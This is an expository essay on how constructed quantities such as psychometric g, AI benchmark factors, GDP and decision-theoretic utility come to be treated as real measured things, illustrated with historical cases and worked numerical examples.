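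Van der Maas and colleagues reject the possible objection that T is g under another name, because T is a sum of unrelated parts. One person may have a high total because of an exceptional memory, another because of a gift for language, and a third because they have no marked weakness. Two people with the same T may therefore have nothing else in common, whereas on the reflective account two people with the same g have the same amount of whatever makes people good at tests.

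When abilities all strengthen one another equally, as in this simulation, mutualism implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. To tell the two apart, researchers need other evidence, such as how abilities develop or respond to training. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* cites a review in which people who trained their working memory improved at the skills they practised but not at other abilities. This is a problem for mutualism, in which improving one ability should improve others. Van der Maas and colleagues reply in the 2017 paper that weak and scattered links are enough to produce a positive manifold. In the simulation above, raising one limit by a full point eventually raises each of the other abilities by only 0.19 points, which a short training study could easily miss. The reply is fair, but it makes mutualism harder to refute.

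### g as an index

If either sampling or mutualism is correct, g belongs in a formative model. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) argue in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* that a person's g score would then be "just another weighted sum of test scores", comparable to the Dow Jones index. Looking for the gene or the brain area "for g" would be fruitless. They compare g with health, which has no genes of its own and no location in the body. They make an exception for components such as working memory, which may well depend on particular processes in the brain.

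There would also be no single correct way to build an intelligence test. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom accept the old definition of intelligence as whatever IQ tests measure, but they would choose among tests by how well the tests predict success at school or work. They even allow that the number of books a person owns might count toward the score.

An index can still correlate with features of the body. For example, researchers have found small to moderate correlations between g and brain size, as expected if brain size affects some of the abilities that g summarizes. Such a correlation does not show that g is located in the brain, just as a link between smoking and poor health does not show that health is located in the lungs.

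The search for a seat of g may be mistaken even if g is a real common cause. The evolutionary psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposed that g is a mechanism that evolved to solve unfamiliar problems, such as how to cross a flooded river. Borsboom and Dolan (2006) replied in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation* that a source of differences between people need not be a mechanism inside anyone. For example, birth weight could be a common cause of later differences in health and athletic ability, but people have no organ for birth weight. Biologists might still discover what makes people differ in g, just as they can study why some babies are heavier than others.

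### Gould's charge and the replies

Gould supported his charge with a deliberately silly example. His age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, his pet turtle's weight and the average distance between galaxies had all increased over a period of years. They would therefore correlate strongly and have a large first component, but that component would not correspond to anything real. He added that we could not tell even from a meaningful component what caused it, because children may do well on every test through inheritance or because they are well fed and well taught.

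He also argued that g depends on how the analyst chooses to describe the correlations. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone had described such data in terms of several separate abilities, without g. Defenders of g answered that Thurstone's abilities were themselves correlated, so a general factor reappeared one level up. This reappearance shows that the positive manifold persists under a different description. It is not independent evidence of a cause, since a set of positively correlated abilities will yield a general factor just as a set of positively correlated tests does.

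Shalizi goes further than Gould in suggesting that tests correlate because psychologists accept new tests only if they correlate with old ones. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* gives good evidence against this. The designers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson test regarded g as a statistical artefact, yet all its parts correlated positively. In a study of twins raised apart, the participants took 42 tests from three separately designed sets, and all 861 correlations were positive. The positive manifold is therefore a fact about people that any theory of intelligence has to explain. Sampling and mutualism are also attempts to explain it, so it does not favour g over them.

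The same study found that the general factors from the three sets of tests were statistically indistinguishable. A theory without a common cause can produce this agreement, though in the essay it is used as evidence against sampling, on the grounds that different tests should draw on different abilities and so give different totals. If one divides the 16 abilities in the mutualism simulation, which has no common cause, into two groups of eight, the groups' totals correlate at about 0.89. A factor analysis, which allows for what is peculiar to each ability, would find the same general factor in both groups.

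Defenders of g also point to its practical value. In a large British study that the essay describes, g at age 11 accounted for about 59% of the differences in pupils' mathematics results some five years later, and for 18% in art and design. Across 25 subjects, verbal ability added an average of only 2.2% to what g could explain. Shalizi accepts that an IQ score can predict outcomes, but not that this makes it a cause. Whether it is a cause or an index, the general score contains most of the useful information for predicting school results.

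The most important reply is that g may be real even if it has many independent parts. Jensen rejected the sampling model but regarded it as an alternative account of g, not a refutation. The essay compares g with height, which is the sum of many bone lengths but still a real dimension on which people differ.

The comparison with height shows that a total can be something real, but height has two advantages over g. The lengths of bones can be added without weighting them, whereas a total of test scores depends on which tests are chosen and how they are weighted. Height also has effects of its own, since a tall person has trouble with a low doorway whether the extra length is in the legs or the neck. To make the same case for g, researchers would have to show that people with equal totals but different strengths have similar outcomes in the ways that matter. The finding about verbal ability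 is some evidence of this for school results.

Van der Maas and colleagues distinguish psychometric g, which summarises the positive manifold, from psychological g, a single quantity that would explain it. Hardly anyone disputes psychometric g, and much of the disagreement arises because people treat evidence for it as evidence for psychological g. That inference is mathematically invalid, because a single cause, thousands of overlapping abilities, or abilities that help one another grow would each produce a large first factor.

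It does not refute psychological g itself. Shalizi compares factor analysis to a watch stopped at twelve, which is no evidence that it is noon, though it may be noon. To establish a single cause, researchers would need to identify it by some means other than the test scores and show that changing it changes performance across the tests. They have proposed mental energy, processing speed, working memory and brain size, among others, but after a century of research none is generally accepted as the one source of g.

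### The same question about AI benchmarks

Researchers now apply factor analysis to AI models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 language models and ten benchmarks, and calls this "strong evidence" for a general capability. A high percentage alone cannot establish that, because the factor could instead reflect the tendency of newer and larger models to do better at everything.

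*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that allowing for model size reduced the average correlation between 19 tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the pattern but leaves much of it unexplained. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. The main factor closely followed release date, much as Gould's correlations reflected the passage of time. A standard rule for counting factors indicated only one, yet three factors predicted scores on a withheld benchmark slightly better than a single average did, at least with linear methods. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using data from more than 4,000 models, and each left some correlations unexplained.

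*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles introducing language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended.

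## How a constructed number comes to look objective

The mathematics of correlated tests shows how psychologists could mistake a summary for a cause. But most people who rely on official numbers have never seen the calculations behind them and still take many of the numbers for plain facts. To explain why, sociologists and historians have traced particular numbers from the offices that produce them to the people who use them.

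A constructed number can look objective partly because the word "objective" has at least three meanings. Suppose a machine marks a multiple-choice history exam. The marks are objective in the sense that they are free of personal discretion, since no examiner can favour a pupil. They are also objective in the sense that observers will agree on them, since any machine with the same answer key gives the same marks. In a third sense, a result is objective if it is true of something independent of the exam, such as how well a pupil understands history. The marks could fail to be objective in this sense because the answer key contains mistakes, or because the questions test only dates.

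### How claims lose their qualifications

In the mid-1970s the sociologist Bruno Latour spent nearly two years in a laboratory at the Salk Institute that studied brain hormones. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), he and the sociologist Steve Woolgar sorted scientists' statements into five types, from open conjectures to facts so familiar that nobody bothers to state them. Claims in between come with a qualification, such as the name of the team that made them or a remark that the evidence is thin. Other researchers tend to drop these qualifications as they repeat a claim.

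Latour and Woolgar's main example was TRF, a substance the brain uses to control the thyroid gland. During the 1960s researchers argued about what it was made of and even whether it existed. In 1969 two rival teams established that it was a chain of three amino acids. Later papers simply stated the structure, and researchers in other fields used TRF without knowing about the dispute. Latour and Woolgar noticed that scientists then reversed the order of events. They had started with a claim about a substance, but once nobody disputed the claim, they explained it by pointing to the substance, which had supposedly existed all along.

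Latour and Woolgar concluded that a fact's apparent independence is a result of scientific work and not its cause. TRF is a poor example for so strong a conclusion. Chemists could make the molecule from its formula and check that it acted like the natural substance, so they had good grounds for dropping the qualifications. But people also drop qualifications when nobody has run such a test, and a reader who sees only the final statement cannot tell whether anyone did.

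### Rules in place of judgement

Theodore Porter, a historian of science, argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt strict rules of calculation mainly when outsiders distrust them. One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the expected benefits of federal flood-control projects to exceed their costs, but left the engineers much freedom to decide what counted as a benefit. Railway and electricity companies that stood to lose business challenged the engineers' figures, as did rival government agencies, whose own methods could give a different answer for the same river. In 1950 a committee of the agencies proposed common rules. French state engineers, who came from elite schools and had more secure authority, also calculated costs and benefits but kept more room for their own judgement.

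Porter calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". If the rules fix a value for each visit to a reservoir, an engineer can't inflate the benefits of a powerful senator's dam, and two engineers should get the same total. But somebody had to choose that value, and its use by every engineer is no evidence that a visit is worth that much.

### Treating unlike things as equivalent

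The French statistician Alain Desrosières, author of *The Politics of Large Numbers* (1993), a history of official statistics, held that quantifying means first agreeing on a convention and then measuring. Before statisticians can count the unemployed, for example, they must decide which people to treat as the same. Under the international definition, anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week is employed. A student who babysat for an hour and a nurse who worked for fifty each count as one employed person, while someone who has given up looking for a job does not count as unemployed. Once interviewers have applied these rules to thousands of people, newspapers can report that unemployment fell by 0.2 points, and few readers will think about the rules behind the figure.

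Desrosières thought that people have to take a figure such as unemployment as given while they argue about what to do, and can question the convention behind it when they argue about whom it leaves out. He did not conclude that unemployment is a fiction, but he saw how statisticians' vocabulary can hide the convention. In the 1990s European statistical offices adopted six criteria of quality, including relevance and accuracy. An office can then ask whether a definition suits its users and whether the figure is accurate. Treating accuracy as a separate question makes it sound as though the quantity existed before anyone chose the definition.

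In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens studied what happens when people commensurate different goods, or put them on one scale. Espeland had examined a plan for a dam in Arizona that would have flooded most of a Yavapai community's reservation. Government analysts compared the dam with other plans by scoring each plan's effects and combining the scores. On such a scale, enough extra water can make up for any loss of land. The Yavapai refused to sell and objected to the comparison itself, because they did not regard the land as something they could exchange. The government dropped the dam in 1981.

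Commensuration turns a dispute about whether two goods can be traded into a dispute about the rate of exchange. Within the analysis, someone who refuses to trade land for water can only ask for a very high value on the land, which concedes that some amount of water would be enough. The combined score then looks like a discovery about the plans, although the analysts had to decide that land and water could be traded before they could calculate it.

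### When people adjust to the number

People often change what they do to suit a number, as the German foresters did when they planted forests that were easier to count. Espeland and Michael Sauder (2007) described this in *Rankings and Reactivity*, a study of American law schools, which *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. The magazine combined schools' reputations, students' entry test scores, graduates' employment and other indicators into one score. Some schools responded by moving scholarship money from poorer applicants to those with high test scores. Some put students with weaker scores into part-time courses, which the magazine left out of its calculation, and some gave their own graduates temporary jobs.

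Applicants also responded to the rankings. If a school fell a few places for no good reason, strong applicants might go elsewhere, and its students' test scores would then fall. The academics who rated schools' reputations knew little about many of them but had seen earlier rankings, which could influence their ratings. A difference that began as noise could therefore become a real difference between schools. The ranking would then predict well which schools attract the strongest students, even if it was inaccurate when first published and had never been a good guide to teaching quality.

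The philosopher Ian Hacking described a similar process in psychiatry, which he called a looping effect. People change in response to how experts classify them, and the experts then have to revise the classification. His main case was multiple personality. Around 1970, when the diagnosis was rare, a typical patient had two or three personalities. Within about a decade the average was 17. Hacking thought the diagnosis had given unhappy people a new way to be unwell, and he did not accuse them of pretending. Temperature has no looping effect, because a kiln does not change in response to what people believe about its temperature.

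### Kuznets's estimate

Gross domestic product has gone through all of these processes. In 1932, as the Great Depression deepened, the US Senate asked the Department of Commerce for figures on national income. According to *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), a history by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, the senator behind the request wanted more federal spending and needed to know how best to allocate it. The department put the economist Simon Kuznets in charge.

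*National Income, 1929-1932* (Kuznets, 1934) calculates two totals. National income produced is the market value of all the goods and services produced in a year, minus the goods used up in producing them. National income paid out is what individuals received in wages, dividends and other payments. The two differ by what businesses save or lose. In 1932 individuals received $48.9 billion and businesses lost $9.5 billion, so income produced was $39.4 billion.

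| Measure | Fall from 1929 to 1932 | Rough fall after allowing for lower prices |
|---|---|---|
| Income paid out | 40% | 25% |
| Income produced | 53% | 30 to 40% |

Even the business losses depended partly on accounting habits. Firms valued unsold stock at cost or market price, whichever was lower, so their losses looked larger when prices were falling. All four figures show a collapse, so the Depression itself is not in doubt, but exactly how much the economy shrank depends on the definition used.

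### Deciding what counts as production

Kuznets also had to decide what to leave out. He wrote that the volume of housewives' services across 30 million families "must be imposing indeed" (quoted in the blog Conversable Economist, 2017), large enough to change any estimate materially. He excluded them because he considered them part of family life, not the nation's business life. He also left out illegal trades such as bootlegging, which statisticians in some countries have since begun to count. The UK's Office for National Statistics began including prostitution and illegal drugs in 2014, which added roughly £10 billion to a year's GDP.

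Another item he left out was imputed rent, the rent that people living in their own homes would pay as tenants. He put it at about $2.7 billion for 1930, not counting farmhouses. Including it would have raised that year's income paid out by 3.6%. He doubted that simply owning a home counted as taking part in the nation's economic activity. Modern statisticians include imputed rent, for good reason. Without it, if two neighbours swapped identical houses they owned and charged each other $500 a month, they would add $12,000 a year to national production, although both families would be housed just as before.

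The same argument seems to apply to housework. If the neighbours paid each other for childcare, GDP would rise by the full amount of the payments, but the international rules exclude unpaid childcare. The stated reasons are that it is hard to value and that including it would swamp the market activity that governments want to track. These reasons concern usefulness and do not show that renting a house to oneself is production while raising a child is not.

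The boundary was even harder to draw where most people grew their own food. *What is an economy?*, a history of women's work in national accounting, describes how the economist Phyllis Deane tried to estimate the incomes of British colonies in central Africa in the 1940s. Her advisers, who included Richard Stone, a founder of modern national accounting, favoured leaving out activities that involved no market exchange. Deane rejected their advice because the rule would have excluded too much of what people there did for a living.

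### From an estimate to a headline

Kuznets warned in the 1934 report that the welfare of a nation can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national ...". PRIME's *GDP*, an essay from a British network of economists, collects several of his other warnings. He wrote that a definite figure often misleads people into thinking that the object measured is simple and precise. He thought national income was especially open to abuse because opposing social groups fight over it, and an oversimplified argument can be the most effective in such fights. He complained that users read their own ideas of welfare into the figures. Some inferred that a 30% fall in national income meant a 30% fall in welfare, which he said could be true only with "a host of 'ifs'".

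Kuznets kept repeating the warnings, and in *Problems of Interpretation* (1946) he told readers to examine the assumptions about scope before interpreting any estimate. When his eight-year study of American income between the wars appeared, Time magazine mentioned his "penumbra of conceptual and statistical vagueness" and then moved on to the conclusions that would interest laymen. The journalist did not misreport anything, but a reader who repeated one of the conclusions would probably have left out the caveat, which is how qualifications disappear in Latour and Woolgar's account.

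Governments meanwhile found more uses for the figure. During the Second World War, American officials used gross national product, a close relative of GDP that counts military spending as output, to work out how much the country could produce for the army. Kuznets had wanted to subtract spending on armaments, which he regarded as a cost. According to van de Ven's course on national accounting (2022), a League of Nations committee agreed on common definitions in 1947, the first worldwide System of National Accounts followed in 1953, and the Marshall Plan, under which the United States financed Europe's recovery, helped to spread the method. Communist countries used a different total, net material product, which left out most services. Statisticians on each side could therefore agree among themselves about the size of an economy and disagree with the other side, even when nobody had made a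 mistake.

BEA praises the 1934 report for its "objective data". The praise is fair if it means that statisticians followed published methods and others could check their sums, but misleading if it means that they simply observed a quantity called national income. Kuznets, in *The Concept of National Income*, denied that calculating it had ever relied on objective observation alone. More than ninety years after his warning, GDP is still the number that governments watch most closely, according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*. Some governments have also manipulated their growth figures, but the conventions for calculating GDP can mislead people even when every statistician is honest.

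### Ghana in 2010 and Ireland in 2015

On 5 November 2010 Ghana's statistical service raised its estimate of the country's GDP from $15.7 billion to $25.6 billion, or by 63%, according to the Center for Global Development's *Ghana Says, Hey, Guess What?*, a blog post published that day. Writing for LSE in 2013, the economic historian Morten Jerven put the activity that earlier estimates had missed at about $13 billion, more than the $9.9 billion difference between those figures. The revision moved Ghana from the low-income to the lower-middle-income group of countries without changing anyone's actual income.

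The jump came from a change of base year. The BBC's *How to boost GDP stats by 60%* explains that where data are sparse, statisticians choose a year with unusually good information and build their estimates for later years on it. Ghana replaced its base year of 1993, when mobile phone companies were tiny, with 2006. Tribe and Huq (2019), in *Ghana's new national income data series*, add that the statisticians moved from the 1968 edition of the United Nations' rules to the 1993 edition, so they changed some definitions as well as the data. Jerven and Ebo Duncan, who traced the causes of the revision, warn that many other countries have outdated base years. Nigeria updated its base year in 2014, and its GDP figure rose by 89%.

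In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office announced that real GDP had grown by 26.3% in 2015, up from an earlier estimate of 7.8%. The economist Paul Krugman called the result "leprechaun economics". Employment had grown by less than 3%. GDP jumped because a few multinational companies had moved valuable intellectual property, such as patents, to their Irish subsidiaries. When an Irish subsidiary owns a design and pays a factory abroad to make the product, the sales can count as Irish exports under the rules even if the goods never pass through Ireland. Much of the profit then counts towards Irish GDP, though little of it reaches people who live in Ireland.

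Ghana's statisticians were mainly correcting an error, since most of what they added was real sales that the old estimate should have included. The Irish statisticians had applied the rules properly, but it would have been a mistake to read 26.3% as growth in what Irish residents produced or could spend. Better data could not have prevented that mistake, so the Irish office built another measure, modified gross national income, which removes some of the effects of multinational companies. For 2016 it came to about €189 billion, while GDP was about €276 billion.

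### The 2025 rules

Governments have since agreed on a new edition of the rules, which the UN Economic and Social Council's resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) recommends as the international standard. The Council adopted the resolution without a vote on 10 June 2025. A UN summary published before the decision listed twelve conceptual changes, four of which affected gross or net domestic product. One of the twelve treats data as an asset, so a company's spending on recording its customers' behaviour can count as investment.

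For some countries, the largest change concerns natural resources. Under the 2008 rules, statisticians recorded the depletion of an oil field as a change in the volume of the country's assets, outside the production account. Under the new rules, they will record it as a cost of production, like the wearing out of machinery (Singh 2025). Suppose a country has a GDP of 500, its machinery loses 60 in value, and it uses up oil worth 40. Its net domestic product is 440 under the old rules and 400 under the new ones, while GDP stays at 500. The working group of international agencies behind the revision kept a separate name for the figure of 440, "domestic product, net of consumption of fixed capital" (ISWGNA 2024).

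Net figures would also have made the Irish jump smaller, because patents lose value as they age and GDP does not deduct that loss. Finance Middle East, reporting the International Monetary Fund's account, says the new rules should deal better with companies that hold designs in one country and manufacture in another. It expects countries to adopt the rules by 2029 or 2030. EU Reporter lists well-being and sustainability among the edition's main concerns, but unpaid housework remains outside GDP. Statisticians can report it in a supplementary account, one of several kinds of table meant to accompany the headline figure.

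### What the conventions achieve

A defender of GDP can accept this history and answer that the conventions are its chief merit. Members of the European Union contribute to a common budget largely in proportion to their national incomes. If each finance minister could define income to suit their own country, no government would trust another's figure. A published rule stops countries from choosing their own definitions, whether or not it captures any country's one true income.

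Common scales also let people argue about matters that were once hard to raise. Nineteenth-century investigators studied the household budgets of the working classes, but questioning the wealthy in the same way and comparing the answers would have been unthinkable. Twentieth-century surveys put different classes, and women and men, on the same scale, which let campaigners show how unequal they were. GDP helps governments fight recessions. In PRIME's example, output has fallen by £100 billion and each pound of public spending raises it by £2.50, so the government needs to spend £40 billion to make up the loss. A finance minister can do this calculation without assuming that GDP measures well-being.

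The defender can add that many real things exist only because people agree on them. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle gives the example of money. A banknote is money because people accept it as money, but a tenant who regards it as mere paper still owes the rent. GDP also has real effects. EU rules limit government deficits to 3% of GDP. If a country's deficit is 3% of GDP and its GDP then rises by 26% for the reasons Ireland's did, the same deficit falls to about 2.4% of GDP, and its government can borrow more within the limit.

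These are good reasons to keep GDP and to reject the idea that whatever people construct must be arbitrary or unreal. They support the claim that a country's GDP is a fact, given the rules, about what people in it produced and sold, but not the further claim that it is an amount of welfare. General agreement is enough to make a ten-pound note worth ten pounds. If every government agreed to treat GDP per head as the amount of welfare in a country, the number would become more influential, but the agreement would not make a patient in pain any better off.

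## Utility: what the number in decision theory measures

Utility is the number that decision theorists use to represent a person's preferences. A mathematical theorem guarantees that if someone's preferences are consistent enough, numbers can be assigned to every outcome to represent them. This seems to give utility a firmer basis than GDP, for which statisticians could have chosen different conventions. The theorem doesn't establish whether the numbers are amounts of anything, though many people still take "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, as it once did.

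### How two ideas came to share a name

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham defined an object's utility as its tendency to produce pleasure or happiness, or to prevent pain. William Stanley Jevons brought this definition into economics in the 1870s. As Broome (1999) recounts in *‘Utility’*, economists later began using the word for the good itself rather than the tendency to produce it, so a person's utility came to mean how well off she was. Utilitarians hold that the best action produces the largest total of this good across everyone it affects.

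By the 1930s many economists doubted that anyone could measure such amounts. They could observe choices, but a woman who picks tea over coffee shows that she prefers tea, not how much she prefers it. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences between gambles reveal more than a ranking. They kept the word "utility" for the resulting number, though they said they had practically defined it as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

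### From gambles to numbers

A gamble, in this theory, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has several equivalent versions. The one that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) use in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* has four main axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
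- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still prefers it when someone mixes the same chance of a third gamble into both.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when A is likely enough, and worse than B when C is likely enough.

If a person's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a way to give each outcome x a number u(x) so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

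EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Suppose a village is discussing a swimming pool, a library and a concert hall. Bob likes the hall most and the pool least, so a researcher gives the hall 1 and the pool 0. She then asks him to compare getting the library for certain with a gamble that gives either the hall or the pool, and to say what chance of the hall would make the two equally good. If he answers 60%, the library gets 0.6. She can now predict choices she has not asked about. A coin toss between the hall and the library has an expected utility of 0.8, so Bob should find it as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of the hall and a 20% chance of the pool.

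The researcher chose the 0 and the 1 herself. She could multiply all Bob's numbers by any positive constant and add any constant, and the new numbers would represent his preferences equally well. Utility is therefore measurable only on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. The ratios between differences stay the same on every version of the scale. The difference in utility between the pool and the library is always 0.6 of the difference between the pool and the hall, and 0.6 is the chance that Bob named.

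### Ann and Bob

The village cannot afford the hall, so it must choose between the pool and the library. Ann wants the pool, and her utilities are 1 for the pool and 0 for the library. A councillor decides to add up the utilities.

| | Pool | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bob, with his numbers doubled | 0 | 1.2 |
| New total | 1 | 1.2 |

With the original numbers, the pool has the higher total. Doubling Bob's numbers gives the library the higher total but changes none of his preferences. The hall now has a utility of 2 for him, and he would still exchange the library for a 60% chance of the hall, since 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, the library's new utility. Moving Bob's zero does not affect which total is higher, because adding 5 to both his numbers adds 5 to both totals. The problem is that the theorem gives Ann and Bob separate units and no rate for converting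 one into the other. The blog essay *Pinpointing Utility* treats comparing utilities between people as a "type error", a programmer's term for applying an operation to data that do not support it.

If the councillor announces that the pool would give the village more satisfaction, he has mistaken a record of preferences for an amount of something inside the villagers. This mistake is reification, and it is easy to make because Bentham used the same word, "utility", for something that was supposed to be an amount one could add.

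The same mistake is possible with only one person. Bob's 0.6 need not mean that he would get 60% as much pleasure from moving from the pool to the library as from moving from the pool to the hall. He might get half as much, and ask for a 60% chance of the hall because he dislikes risk. Or he might want the library for his neighbour's children and expect no pleasure from it himself. The theorem uses only his preferences, so it cannot distinguish these cases. *Pinpointing Utility* gives an example in which someone puts a day as a whale at 500 tasty sandwiches above a normal day. This means she would exchange one certain sandwich for a 1 in 500 chance of being a whale. It does not mean she would enjoy 500 sandwiches as much as being a whale, since she would be sick of sandwiches long before she had eaten 500.

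### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi thought that the theorem's utility could nevertheless support utilitarianism. In 1955 he published a result, now known as the aggregation theorem, about how a ranking of outcomes for society must relate to the rankings of its members. It has three main premises:

1. Each person's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms.
2. Society's ranking of gambles satisfies them too.
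3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for society, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for society. Economists call this a Pareto principle.

Harsanyi concluded that society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The reason is easiest to see with two people, Ann and Bob. Let V(a, b) be society's number for an outcome that has utility a for Ann and b for Bob, with V(0, 0) = 0. The argument compares two gambles on a coin toss.

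| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Ann a, Bob b | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| Second gamble | Ann a, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob b |

Ann has an even chance of a or 0 in both gambles, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0, so neither of them minds which gamble takes place. By the third premise, the gambles are equally good for society. By the second, society values each at its expected utility, so

½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b)

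and therefore V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b). When Bob's outcome stays at 0, society has to rank gambles as Ann does, which makes V(a, 0) a fixed multiple of a. The same holds for Bob, so

V(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b

where w₁ and w₂ are positive weights. If someone doubles Bob's numbers, his weight halves and society's ranking stays the same. But the weights come from society's ranking, which the theorem takes as given. The councillor, who was trying to work out what that ranking should be, cannot get them from the theorem.

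Critics of the first premise point out that real people often break the axioms, though a defender can read the premise as a claim about what is better for each person, whatever they choose. The economist Peter Diamond criticized the second premise in 1967. If Ann and Bob both need a medicine that can't be divided, and giving it to either would be equally good, the axioms imply that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ann. Many people think the coin toss is fairer.

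The third premise is open to doubt for a similar reason. Suppose a and b stand for equally good lives. In the first gamble above, Ann and Bob always end up equal, and in the second they never do. Someone who cares about equality may prefer the first, even though each person's prospects are the same in both. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont also objected that people may favour a gamble because they are mistaken about the odds. A planner can defer to people's tastes without deferring to their beliefs about facts.

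### A sum of what?

The economist Amartya Sen raised a more basic objection, which John Weymark later made precise. Even if all three premises are true, the theorem yields a sum of the utilities that represent preferences between gambles, whereas utilitarians want a sum of welfare. Sen complained that there was "no independent concept of individual utilities" that social welfare could be the sum of.

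The sum of people's utilities can rank outcomes differently from the sum of their welfare. Suppose that welfare comes in amounts and that each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. Society can give two people 5 units of welfare each, or give one of them 10 and the other nothing. Total welfare is 10 either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Harsanyi's sum of utilities is higher for the equal division, at about 4.47 compared with 3.16 for the unequal one. Ranking outcomes by this sum is prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Harsanyi's premises are compatible with both prioritarianism and its rival, utilitarianism.

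To reach utilitarianism he needs one more premise, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call Bernoulli's hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, one gamble is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. A moderately good life is then no better than an even chance of doubling its welfare or losing all of it, and the philosopher John Broome grants that this looks implausible at first.

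Weymark added that the axioms don't require anyone to use expected utilities. If expected utility represents Bob's preferences, so does its cube, because cubing doesn't change which of two numbers is larger. If the cubes replace the originals, society's number is no longer a weighted sum. Broome and Mathias Risse replied by appealing to the formal theory of measurement. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark accepted that they had found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he denied that it gives a compelling moral reason to prefer one scale.

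Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, tried to close the gap with more mathematics. They start with an old-fashioned utilitarian who already ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and suppose that this ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Total welfare and the sum of utilities must then rank all riskless outcomes the same way. Utility that is the square root of welfare fails this test, as the example of 10 units showed. If people's welfare can vary independently enough, only a straight-line relation between utility and welfare passes it. The proof answers Sen's complaint that Harsanyi had no separate notion of welfare, but only for a utilitarian who accepts the extension to gambles. Someone who thinks caution about one's own welfare can be reasonable will reject that extension.

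### Greaves's reply

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning whether Sen's independent amounts of welfare exist. Movers with cubic boxes can agree on which box is bigger, but they can't say whether a box "twice as big" needs a door twice as wide until they decide whether that means twice the side length or twice the volume. Only a box with twice the side length needs such a door. Greaves suggests that talk of amounts of welfare before the 1940s was similar. People agreed well enough about which lives were better, but their usage did not settle which of several scales measured how much better.

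If so, Harsanyi was free to make the word precise by tying it to choices between gambles, just as physicists after Einstein chose one of two precise meanings that Newton's use of "mass" had left open. Utilitarianism would then have a definite content, and he could ask whether it was true. On this view, Sen was asking for a link between utility and a quantity that nobody had ever specified.

The reply depends first on the claim that ordinary talk did not fix the scale, which is plausible. Most people would agree that a hundred dollars does more for someone who can barely buy food than for someone comfortable, so they compare the sizes of gains. But few could say whether a promotion improved their life by twice as much as a new flat did. Sen held that introspection could supply the numbers. Greaves answers that a feeling of insight is not enough to give a question content, just as claiming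 to sense whether a house is "blorg" would not give that question content.

Greaves also has to show that no other scale better deserves the word. Hedonists, who identify welfare with pleasure, could count the smallest noticeable steps between two levels of pleasure, or measure whatever neurons or hormones turn out to produce it. Greaves points out that such a scale might have many steps where the difference hardly matters and few where it matters a lot. A scale built from judgements about gambles at least reflects how much the differences matter, which is a good reason to prefer it, but she admits that her case is inconclusive.

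The weakest step is assuming that Harsanyi's definition respects what people already meant by "welfare". Many would say that a safe option can be better for someone than a gamble in which she stands to gain as much welfare as she might lose. Under Harsanyi's definition this is a contradiction, because if the safe option is better, the possible loss must be larger than the possible gain. If what they say is true, the definition changes the meaning of "welfare". Greaves could answer that their claim is indeterminate, so the dispute depends on how firmly ordinary usage supports their claim.

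Her reply also covers only one person's scale. She accepts the separate objection that Harsanyi's theorem gives at most a weighted sum, so the councillor still doesn't know how to compare Ann with Bob. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, propose setting everyone's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0, and weighting everyone equally. They call this a moral judgement, and follow the economist Lionel Robbins in holding that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction rests "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". The result also depends on which outcomes are listed. If the hall is included, and Ann likes it no better than the library, the pool beats the library by 1 to 0.6. If the villagers strike off the hall because they cannot afford it, the library becomes Bob's best outcome, his number for it rises to 1, and the pool and library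 tie.

### Is utility a fake number?

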